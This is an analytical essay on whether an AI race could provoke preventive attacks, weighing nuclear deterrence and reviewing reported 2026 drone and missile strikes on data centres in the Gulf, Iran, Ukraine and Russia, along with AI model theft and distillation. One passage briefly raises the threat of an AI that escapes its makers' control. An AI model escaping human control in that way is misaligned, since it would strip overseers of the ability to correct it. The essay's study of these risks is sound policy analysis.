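Burdette and Demelash changed some of their wording between versions. The first version, which they posted in May 2025, describes scenarios of preventive war. The abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to scenarios of preventive military action and compares the chances of preventive attacks rather than wars. However, the event it describes as having a low probability is still war, which leaves open the possibility of attacks that stop well short of war.

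In the invented example where war costs 0.5, the declining state does not fight. But suppose it could quietly sabotage the rival's project and so keep its odds at 0.7 in the second period. It could then hold out for 0.2 of the prize (0.7 minus the cost of war) instead of nothing. A one-in-four chance of success would be worth 0.05. If the operation cost less than that, including the risk of discovery and retaliation, a government that would not start a war would still have reason to try sabotage.

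One can accept the theory of preventive war and still expect hacking and covert sabotage. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. If they delay the rival by only a few weeks, its odds will improve almost as soon as they would have without the attacks.

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which Mueller co-wrote with Burdette and two RAND colleagues, includes preventive war among the six. According to RAND's summary, AI probably won't cause a big war because leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. Mueller's own chapter adds that an AI race can lead to war only if leaders acquire a motive for attacking and deterrence fails. Wars between states have been rare, especially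 in the past eighty years, even though hatred between governments has always been common.

That record is reassuring about ordinary rivalries, but it is weaker evidence about a race for AGI, because nuclear powers have rarely had reason to think a rival was about to make their weapons useless.

The argument also depends heavily on how quickly AI advances and is adopted. Mueller's chapter assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s, and that economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to absorb it. Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Brundage thinks the strategic position could change within weeks or months. If so, a government that was behind would have little time for the slower responses that the theory allows.

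### Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon's own chapter in the same volume considers how much is at stake. Fearon explains that nuclear weapons, besides having more explosive power, allowed a country to destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for anyone to attempt. American superiority in warheads, tanks and wealth has not changed this, and Fearon argues that superiority in AI would not change it either.

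To escape this vulnerability, the owner of AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. AGI might be very good at interpreting sensor data, but the attack would still depend on thousands of pieces of hardware, and perhaps people, working as planned. If the attack had a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only about 37 per cent. Planners could build in spares, but no country can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

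The defender can also keep making the problem harder by spreading decoys or by choosing routes and hiding places at random, since no amount of intelligence would predict random choices. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who goes further, arguing from theoretical computer science that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer. Fearon's other reasons don't depend on Geist being right, because missing information and unreliable equipment would remain problems even if the computation were feasible.

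Hacking might avoid some of these difficulties. An AGI that broke into a rival's command system could perhaps block the order to retaliate. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A country that feared this could disconnect more of the system from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

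Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can multiply the number of objects the defence has to track. Even if the defence stopped every missile, a country could deliver nuclear weapons by other means, including smuggling them into the enemy's territory in advance. Partly out of concern about American missile defences, Russia has been developing one such alternative, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that can travel long distances under the sea.

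Poseidon is evidence of how a nuclear power behaves when it fears for its deterrent. Russia looked for another way to deliver its weapons and did not bomb the missile defences. But Russia had years to do this, and a country that expected superintelligence within months might not trust its engineers to finish a new weapon in time.

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of conventional war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 to illustrate the limits of cleverness. The German plan worked, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might identify the best gamble available and still lose. Weisiger adds that opponents adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done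 with jamming and nets against drones, and that an army with superb AI would still need factories to replace its losses.

In the two-period model, these arguments mean that p₂ falls much less than a frightened government supposes. A lead in AI could still matter in a dispute over less vital territory. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction that favors the side willing to accept more nuclear risk. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore hold out against a richer, better-armed opponent.

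### Where the dispute remains open

Fearon makes a strong case against the fear of sudden conquest, but not against the other fear that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, of an AI that nobody controls, because he offers no considered view on artificial entities that act for themselves. A submarine that can still launch its missiles gives another government good reason not to invade, but it might not deter an AI that escaped its makers. A government that mainly feared such an AI could accept everything Fearon writes about deterrence and still want to stop the project.

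Nuclear deterrence also protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or allies willing to use them. Attacking a state that hosts large data centres but has neither is much less risky, so the conclusion that war is unlikely applies poorly to such a state.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take more seriously the possibility that AGI could break nuclear deterrence and tempt its owner to attack before others caught up. Fearon objects that anyone arguing this way can assume any capability the laws of physics permit. Fearon admits to having no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but argues that if a government has to plan for such powers, its only rational course is to destroy all work on AI everywhere, including its own, because no government could be trusted with the result. This objection is a good reason to ask for a definite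 account of how deterrence would fail, but it doesn't show that no such account exists. The fact that planning for such powers leads to an unwelcome conclusion is not by itself evidence that AGI couldn't have them.

Deterrence might also survive and become more dangerous. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview published by Rodriguez, argue that AI could encourage arms races, riskier deployments of nuclear weapons and very short response times. Fearon accepts part of this, arguing that if AI improved the prospects of a first strike even slightly, governments would take countermeasures, some of them dangerous. In a severe crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. An attack for that reason would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, so the theory of preventive war is of little use in judging how likely it is.

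### Acting on a mistaken belief

The numbers in the two-period model, like those in the inequality for deterrence, are the attacker's estimates. If Fearon is right and the declining state's chance of winning would really fall only from 0.7 to 0.5, it should wait, but its leaders will attack if they believe that chance will fall to 0.2 and think war would do them little harm. Mueller therefore argues that for deterrence the pace of progress towards AGI matters less than what decision-makers believe about it. Brundage warns that a state which thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike first, even with incomplete information.

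There is a little evidence that beliefs have this effect. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Recommendations in an exercise have no real consequences, and a more aggressive response need not be an attack. Still, the participants were reacting to their own ideas of what AGI was, which is what Mueller would expect.

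Leaders who wrongly think that they will be defenceless in two years still face a rival with working nuclear weapons today. Their fear makes waiting seem more dangerous, but it doesn't make an attack safer. Before attacking, they would also have to believe that the attack would work and that the rival would not respond with a major war. Mueller's example of how this can happen is Japan in 1941, whose leaders found the status quo so unbearable that they began a disastrous war. Mueller thinks China's leaders might feel something similar if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

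The effect of uncertainty is harder to predict. Sarah Kreps, who opens the debate in the same volume, considers the ambiguous years before AGI the most dangerous, because governments that cannot tell what a rival has built tend to assume the worst. She would prefer faster progress that others could observe. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language posting of a paper's abstract, allows that uncertainty might either strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Which happens probably depends on how cautious or frightened the leader is.

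If preventive attack depends on what governments believe about AI, the people who describe AI to them affect the risk of war. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but that persuading them could make a preventive attack more likely. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. The US government has limited control over this, because companies looking for investment have good reasons to make large claims, and they reach more people than the government does.

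### Evidence that would help to decide

Part of Fearon's argument can be tested. A navy could have its best AI search for its own submarines, using only data that an enemy might have and with decoys in the water. If the AI kept finding nearly all of them, in different seas and against crews who were trying to hide, the case for lasting vulnerability would be much weaker. The navy would presumably keep the result secret, and an attacker who could find the submarines would still have to deal with bombers and mobile launchers and hit everything at once.

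The delay between an idea and a working weapon is easier to observe from outside. Fearon and Weisiger both expect factories, supplies and military organisations to slow the effects of AGI. If armed forces began fielding large numbers of AI-designed weapons within weeks of the first design, power could shift much faster than Fearon and Weisiger suppose, and a rival would have less time for countermeasures.

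Military spending is probably better evidence of what governments believe than speeches are. A nuclear power that feared for its deterrent but trusted Fearon's remedies would buy decoys and new means of delivery. If it had lost confidence in those remedies, it would put more effort into ways of attacking data centres and chip factories. A cautious government might do both, so a shift in spending from one to the other would be more informative than the existence of either programme.

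RAND could also repeat its exercises and give half the participants Fearon's argument beforehand. If that half recommended milder responses, it would suggest that mistaken fears about nuclear weapons had caused the aggressive ones, and that better information could reduce the danger. If the responses didn't differ, participants might be more afraid of something the argument doesn't cover, such as losing control of the AI.

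One preventive attack would not refute the view that such attacks are unlikely, since its supporters allow for exceptions. But if one nuclear power openly bombed another's AI project in peacetime, that would be strong evidence against the view. Hidden sabotage would be much weaker evidence, even if it became common, because war is what Burdette and Demelash consider improbable.

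## The view that data centres are struck because they serve a war

Armed forces have long bombed an enemy's power stations, railways and telephone exchanges. Data centres now carry military messages, process satellite images and run the banks that pay soldiers, so an enemy has the same reasons to attack them, whichever country leads in AI. Karl Mueller takes this view when he remarks that a war over Taiwan might bring attacks on either side's AI sector.

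War also makes such an attack easier to justify. In the inequality p × B > C + q × R, the harm from retaliation, R, includes only what the attack adds, and a country already under bombardment expects more bombs whatever it does. Suppose an attack has an even chance of a benefit worth 10 and takes resources worth 1 to mount. In peacetime, certain retaliation that does 50 in harm rules it out, since the expected benefit of 5 is less than the total of 51. If the two countries are already at war and the attack adds only 2 in harm from retaliation, the total falls to 3 and the attack is worthwhile. A few weeks of disruption to the enemy's banks may be enough benefit, even for a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence.

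### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and their first attacks killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing. The same morning, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia call this the first use of physical force against the public cloud, computing that many customers share.

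Amazon at first attributed the outages to power and connectivity problems and only later confirmed the strikes, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, the fire suppression systems caused water damage, and firefighters switched off the generators. The attack disrupted about 60 AWS services in the region, which in turn disrupted payments, banking and consumer apps. AWS splits each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that customers can keep operating if one fails. The drones struck two of the three zones in the Emirates.

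Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, quotes AWS's conclusion in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that they had attacked the data centres to find out their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This explanation is odd, because bombing a data centre is a poor way to find out who uses it, although Iran might have learned something if American operations had visibly faltered. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular buildings. AWS as a company does host the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the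 American armed forces, and it has had long-term contracts with the Israeli military.

The strikes could have served Iran even if the buildings held no military data. Gulf governments want to depend less on oil and have spent heavily to attract foreign technology companies, which requires a reputation for safety. Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest that Iran wanted to damage this reputation, use up its enemies' air defences and hurt American technology shares. Iran also attacked airports, hotels and oil installations, which supports their suggestion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places the Amazon sites among the first targets of Iran's retaliation and reports a later drone attack on Dubai's financial district. A CNN article from August, carried by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes Iran's strategy as countering military might with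 economic pain.

Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that some analysts saw the strikes as a sign of a new kind of war, in which AI has a growing strategic role. They may be right about how armies use AI, but that is a different matter from trying to hold back a rival's research. AI capability was at most a small part of the motive. The Guards cited support for the war under way as their reason, and wrecking general-purpose cloud sites in the Gulf would have done little to slow laboratories whose main data centres are in the United States.

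Iran then widened its threats. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* reports that on 11 March, after a strike on a bank in Tehran, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of possible targets that included the offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the Gulf and Israel. Tasnim explained the list by saying that the war had become one against infrastructure. Iranian claims to have hit a Microsoft site remain unconfirmed.

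Iran also threatened Stargate UAE by name. OpenAI is a partner in this advanced AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which was originally planned to cover about ten square miles. An attack there would damage AI development much more directly than the March strikes did. But when Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and undersea cables would be targets, the warning applied only if the fighting resumed. A government that wanted to stop American AI for its own sake would have no reason to attach that condition. The threats make more sense as pressure on Gulf rulers and American companies, who might press Washington not to restart the war.

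Even so, the attacks may have slowed construction of AI infrastructure. Martin notes that the Stargate UAE plan has reportedly been under review since the attacks, and that insurance in the region has become more expensive. Neither AWS nor its competitors can promise customers that the disruption won't happen again.

### Computing sites in Iran

The United States and Israel bombed computing sites too. On 11 March a missile destroyed a building belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) describes it as a digital security centre, while The Jerusalem Post calls it the bank's data centre. Iran's foreign minister called it a bank branch full of employees.

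The motive for the strike is clearer than the exact use of the building. Bank Sepah pays much of the Iranian military, including the Revolutionary Guards, and Iran International reported that the bank was processing military salaries when the missile hit. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted its services the day before. Neither attack has an evident connection to AI. An attacker who wants to stop soldiers' pay has good reason to hit a country's payroll computers whether or not that country has advanced AI.

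The strike on Sharif University of Technology, also in Tehran, is harder to explain this way. American or Israeli aircraft bombed the university on the night of 5–6 April. The Iranian agency Fars said the strike hit the data centre that supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services (News, *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital*, 2026). Satellite images from 12 June still showed the damage. The university's president told reporters that the centre had been training AI models in Persian for two years and served hundreds of Iranian companies (Al Jazeera, *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران*, 2026). The president believed that the enemy had destroyed it to keep Iran from mastering AI.

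This is the only strike of 2026 that someone directly involved has attributed to AI development, and that person was speaking for the victim, without access to the attackers' plans. The United States and Israel say their campaign targeted Iran's military capabilities and related infrastructure. The other targets make it unlikely that AI was singled out. Iran's science minister counted at least 30 damaged universities, and strikes also hit a laboratory for the physics of light, a satellite development laboratory, and the Pasteur Institute.

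Those targets, however, are hard to explain if attackers care only about the current war. A university's satellite laboratory probably contributes little to this month's fighting. Destroying it does more to limit what Iran can build in later years, which is a preventive aim, and Sharif's AI centre may have been on the list for the same reason. If so, the attackers used the war to set back Iranian science as a whole. They could have had this aim without fearing Iranian superintelligence, which Iran had no prospect of building.

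### Russia's strikes and Ukraine's reply

Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years before data centres became regular targets. From 23 September 2026, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, by Tom's Hardware's count. Internet connections failed across much of the country and television broadcasts stopped. The file-sharing site 1337x went offline for a time because its servers happened to be in one of the damaged buildings.

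Russia's defence ministry announced a military reason for almost every strike. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, lists several. The ministry said that De Novo's data centre in Kyiv processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army, that New-Telco's data centre exchanged internet traffic for the Ukrainian defence ministry, and that United DC's carried the secret services' international communications. Reports of outages confirm that civilians relied on the data centres, but Russia's claims about their military tenants are harder to check.

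The attacks continued in the early hours of 2 December, when Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro that the ministry said gave the Ukrainian army fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images. That night, drones also struck warehouses in Odesa and Pryluky that the ministry said stored military cargo. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* relays another announcement, in which the ministry listed the server rooms of MKM Telecom along with an oil refinery, electrical substations and a locomotive. Russian planners seem to regard a data centre as one more part of the supply system, and none of the ministry's reasons concerns Ukraine's ability to develop AI.

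Ukraine replied in the second week of October. Its main targets belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine; Sberbank, the country's largest bank; and VK, which owns the social network VKontakte.

| Date | Owner and place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, and the whole site shut down |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of service |
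| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | The whole site shut down |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | No disruption, according to Sberbank |
| 18 October | VK, near St Petersburg | Services normal, according to VK |

The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) describes the strike at Sasovo as the first confirmed one on Russian data infrastructure since the invasion of 2022. The total for October is less certain. Most reports give five, but the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) counts six of the 12 large data centres that the three companies own. UA.News' *Росія планує ховати дата-центри під землею через удари українських дронів* adds a site connected with Russia's tax service.

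Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre but had not prepared to lose three important ones in four days, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The Kaluga centre alone had a power capacity of 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 server racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Because so many companies rented computing from Yandex, the disruption spread well beyond its own customers. People could not pay for shopping or open their stored photographs, commercial courts postponed hearings, and some state news agencies went offline. Yandex's taxi drivers took bookings by telephone and received addresses by text message.

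### How much damage the October strikes did

Estimates of the recovery time differ partly because some cover restoring services and others cover repairing the buildings and equipment, which takes longer. Yandex had its main services working again by the end of October and opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). The newspaper Kommersant estimated that full repair would take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), while most of the experts the Associated Press cited expected months or even years.

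The sites that Ukraine hit had held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity. Kommersant's *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* (2026) gives Yandex's share of the loss as 115 megawatts, in a market where demand for 150 to 200 megawatts already exceeded what was available. According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Yandex told customers that 2.84 per cent of the data in its cloud was permanently lost, because the equipment was beyond repair and its owners had kept no backup of the data on the platform.

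The most important question for Russian AI was what had happened to Yandex's three supercomputers, which train its language models. Reports differed on how many were at the struck sites. The first Reuters account, in Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026), counted two, whereas Martin counts all three. Both figures were right when published, because two of the machines, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir, which the drones hit three days later.

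All three supercomputers run on A100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2020. The two at Sasovo had 2,688 A100s in total, according to 2021 specifications cited in Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). In November 2021 the three ranked 19th, 36th and 40th in the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but by June 2026 they had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st. They are still valuable to Yandex because sanctions make it hard for the company to buy anything better.

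Many people assumed that the fires had destroyed the machines. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises a plausible account of how this happened, from the Russian science publication T-invariant. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so the cooling system would have drawn soot into the racks and caused short circuits far from the flames. T-invariant thought cleaning the servers might take half a year and replacing ruined A100 GPUs several years.

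The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports Yandex's announcement on 26 October that all three supercomputers were unharmed. Yandex said it had moved them to safer places, where they would resume training language models. If that is true, the forecasts of a years-long delay were wrong, and so was the Fortune headline, which quotes a Russian internet activist speaking four days before the announcement. Yandex has commercial reasons to play down the damage, and it gave no date for restarting the machines. But two weeks later it admitted, against its commercial interest, that it had lost customers' data, so its statement about the supercomputers deserves some weight. Even undamaged machines cannot train models while engineers move and reconnect them, so the strikes probably delayed Yandex's AI work by weeks at least.

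### What Ukraine wanted

President Volodymyr Zelensky said the Yandex strikes were a response to similar Russian attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, according to UNN's *Three out of three. Ukrainian FP-1 drones hit the last supercomputer*. The timing fits, since the first Yandex strike came about two weeks after Russia began its own series of attacks. The strikes were also part of a wider campaign in which Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and the warehouses of the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, groups them with other attacks on infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on.

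Zelensky has also pointed out that Russia's digital services are more centralised than Ukraine's. A strike of the same size therefore does more damage in Russia. This is a good reason to retaliate against data centres, and it does not depend on Yandex having trained language models.

LB.ua, the Ukrainian news site, also argues that the strikes have military effects. Russian data centres are used to coordinate military supplies and process intelligence, it says, so the loss of servers causes confusion behind the front. This is plausible, but LB.ua offers much better evidence that payments and taxi apps failed than that the Russian army was affected. Zelensky suggested that the strikes had also made pro-Russian bots less active on social media, and LB.ua cites Ukrainian analysts who observed a decline. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had disrupted Russian disinformation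 campaigns.

A planner who wanted to damage Russian AI would have chosen similar targets. Sasovo and Vladimir housed Yandex's supercomputers, and the Balakovo site is due to receive Russia's largest one in 2027. The headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) calls the Balakovo strike an attack on AI. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's two main AI developers, so almost any campaign against big Russian data centres would hit the country's AI industry.

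The other targets suit an attacker who wants to cause outages, but hitting them would do little to stop AI research. Yandex's Kaluga data centre mainly housed internal services and none of the company's supercomputers, and VK's data centre served a social network. At first there was some doubt whether Ukraine had aimed at Yandex at Sasovo, because the data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* did not establish which was the target. The strikes on two more Yandex sites within three days make it improbable that Yandex was hit by accident.

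The two kinds of use are hard to separate even inside a single building. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) quotes an interview in which a Yandex executive explained that the company's software detects when users' requests fall off in the evening and reassigns some of the servers to training models until morning. The same chip might be used to answer a question about bus times in the afternoon and to train a language model after midnight, so an attacker who hits it damages both activities, whatever the purpose of the attack.

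Russia's position in AI also makes a preventive motive unlikely. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's biggest data centre* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, puts Yandex and Sberbank up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders. Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind. The first estimate covers the two companies' models and the second covers the whole field, which may explain some of the difference, but they are hard to reconcile. On either estimate, Russia was nowhere near a monopoly on advanced AI, and Martin expects the strikes to have a minimal effect on the global race.

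AI matters to Russia mainly for its economy. The Kremlin hopes that it will raise productivity and make up for a labour shortage that the war has worsened. Damage to AI was therefore probably a welcome side benefit for Ukraine, like damage to online shopping. A Ukrainian effort to find and attack the supercomputers in their new locations would count against this reading, because the move has left them serving far fewer ordinary customers than a 63-megawatt data centre does.

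No truce has covered data centres. Ukraine stopped attacking Russian refineries for two weeks in October, reportedly at the demand of President Donald Trump, who blamed the attacks for higher fuel prices. *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, describes Russia and Ukraine bombing each other's industry and energy supply again in late November. The refinery pause probably overlapped with the strike on VK. Ukraine may have found data centres attractive targets because hitting them does not raise petrol prices for American voters.

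### Whether a shared data centre is a lawful target

The law of war lets armed forces attack only military objectives. Under the usual definition, from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* summarises comments to Politico in which Kubo Mačák, a specialist in this law, applied the definition to the Yandex strikes. Storing military intelligence or running military AI tools could meet the first condition, but hosting propaganda accounts or bot networks would not, so the supposed fall in bot activity is no legal defence of the strikes. A wish to retaliate meets neither condition.

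A cloud data centre may hold an army's maps and a hospital's appointments on neighbouring racks. Jarnecki and Sylvia explain that military use can make such a data centre a lawful target, but that an attacker can rarely establish whether there is any. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's data is. They also move work between sites with little or no interruption, which makes it harder to meet the second condition, that the strike bring a military advantage. If the army's software was running in another country a few minutes after the strike, the attacker may have gained no advantage.

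A data centre that passes both parts of the test can still be unlawful to attack, because the law also forbids attacks that would do harm to civilians that is excessive for the military gain. This harm can be serious even if nobody dies, and Jarnecki and Sylvia include outages, lost data and the effect on other essential services. They doubt that the presence of American or Israeli military work would have been enough to justify the strikes on AWS. Jarnecki thinks Ukraine's strikes on Yandex probably broke the law too.

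In its announcements, the Russian defence ministry attributes a military use to each data centre, which fits the first condition. But the announcements are weaker evidence of Russia's motives because a government has a legal reason to claim a military purpose whether or not that was why it attacked. The Bank Sepah strike hit computers used to pay soldiers, and lawyers disagree about whether financing an army counts as contributing to military action.

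A laboratory that is only trying to build a more capable AI would be harder to fit within the definition. An attacker could argue that the rival intended to use the AI for weapons, since the treaty considers an object's intended use. But an advantage that depends on research succeeding years later is hardly definite. A government that bombed such a laboratory during a war would therefore have a stronger legal case if it cited any military work the laboratory's computers were already doing. Its public explanation would then be much like Russia's, even if its real aim was to stop the research.

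### If the war were over Taiwan

The 2026 attacks on data centres are good evidence that governments at war will hit computing sites for ordinary military and economic reasons. They don't show what a government would do if it feared that a rival was about to build superintelligence, because none of the countries whose data centres were attacked was about to do so. A war over Taiwan would put the two leading AI powers on opposite sides, and the same data centres could then be attacked both for ordinary wartime reasons and out of fear of superintelligence.

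In a war, Chinese planners would have ordinary military reasons to attack American AI companies' infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which supply or own much of the computing behind American AI, share a contract worth up to $9 billion to provide cloud computing to the American armed forces. An attack on their data centres to disrupt the war effort would also damage AI research, as happened on a small scale at Yandex. American planners could reason the same way about any Chinese cloud company that worked for the Chinese military.

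The fighting would also threaten the supply of new chips, since Taiwan makes a large share of the advanced ones. Either side would find it much harder to replace chips lost in a bombed data centre, as sanctions have made Yandex's ageing A100s difficult to replace. The benefit of destroying a data centre, B in the inequality, would therefore rise during the war, even for a government that had given no thought to AI beforehand.

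Distance would protect the American sites from attacks like those by Ukraine and Iran. Ukrainian drones flew hundreds of kilometres to reach Yandex, and Virginia is more than 10,000 kilometres from China. China would have to use long-range missiles, cyberattacks, or saboteurs who launched drones from inside the United States, as Ukrainian agents did from inside Russia when they attacked Russian bombers in 2025. American data centres in Asia and the Gulf would be easier to reach. Chinese data centres near the coast would be within range of American bombers and of missiles from ships and submarines.

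Both countries also have nuclear weapons, but these don't protect data centres from every attack. Ukraine, which has none, bombed data centres in nuclear-armed Russia five times in eleven days, and Russia responded with more drones and conventional missiles. By then, though, Ukraine had been hitting targets deep inside Russia for years, so these strikes did little to escalate the war. In the first days of a war over Taiwan, by contrast, the American government might not know whether a missile heading for Virginia was aimed at a data centre or at the Pentagon nearby.

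## The view that rivals would rather steal AI than destroy it

A government at peace that wants advanced AI has more to gain from copying a rival's model or methods than from wrecking its data centres. The victim may not notice the theft for months, and governments have long put up with one another's industrial spying without going to war over it.

In the inequality p × B > C + q × R, the benefit B is larger for theft than for destruction because the thief gets something it can use. Secrecy lowers q, the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and the punishment R is small as long as the usual responses are prosecutions and sanctions. R may not stay small, though. In written testimony to a congressional committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called the methods of stealing and subverting American AI "inherently escalatory" and thought that, taken to their limit, they would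 involve China's security services.

### Why a follower wants the leader to keep going

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes China as a possible "fast follower", which would copy American advances and try to apply them better. If China chose this strategy, it would have good reason not to attack preventively, because an attack would stop the research it meant to copy. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory, and so fear American success less. Mueller offers this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and most of the chapter is about deterring China if it does want to attack.

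The choice between theft and sabotage can depend on how much harm a follower expects from the leader's progress, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year of that progress is worth 10 to a follower that can copy it. Theft has an 80 per cent chance of working, and its drawbacks, including the risk of discovery, amount to 1, so its expected value is 7. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the leader for that year and leaves nothing to copy, and its drawbacks amount to 6 because the risk of retaliation is greater. Sabotage is then the better choice only if the follower expects the leader's progress to do it more than 26 in harm. A government that sees the leader as an ordinary competitor would put the harm far below that, while one that expects the leader to gain a monopoly on superintelligence might put it in the hundreds.

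AI companies that are behind can follow the leader very closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company MiniMax of training its models on answers from Anthropic's model, Claude. When Anthropic released a new version during this campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its queries to it within 24 hours. Sabotaging the new Claude would also have deprived MiniMax of a model it was using for training.

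The drawback of copying is that the copier stays behind. The Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." "Never" is too strong, since a company can add its own research to what it copies, and according to Mueller, China could win by using AI more widely even if its models were slightly worse. The strategy is not unique to China. The CNAS report that raised the idea of intervening against a Chinese project also advised Washington to prepare to steal AGI if China developed it first.

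### When theft would not be enough

A stolen model reflects the leader's work only up to the day of the theft. If the leader replaces its models every four months and the thief needs three months to steal one and get it running, the thief matches the leader for about a month. If AI speeds up research until the leader replaces its models monthly, the stolen model is obsolete before the thief can run it. The thief could use the stolen model to develop a better one, but would probably still be behind if the leader had a newer model and more chips.

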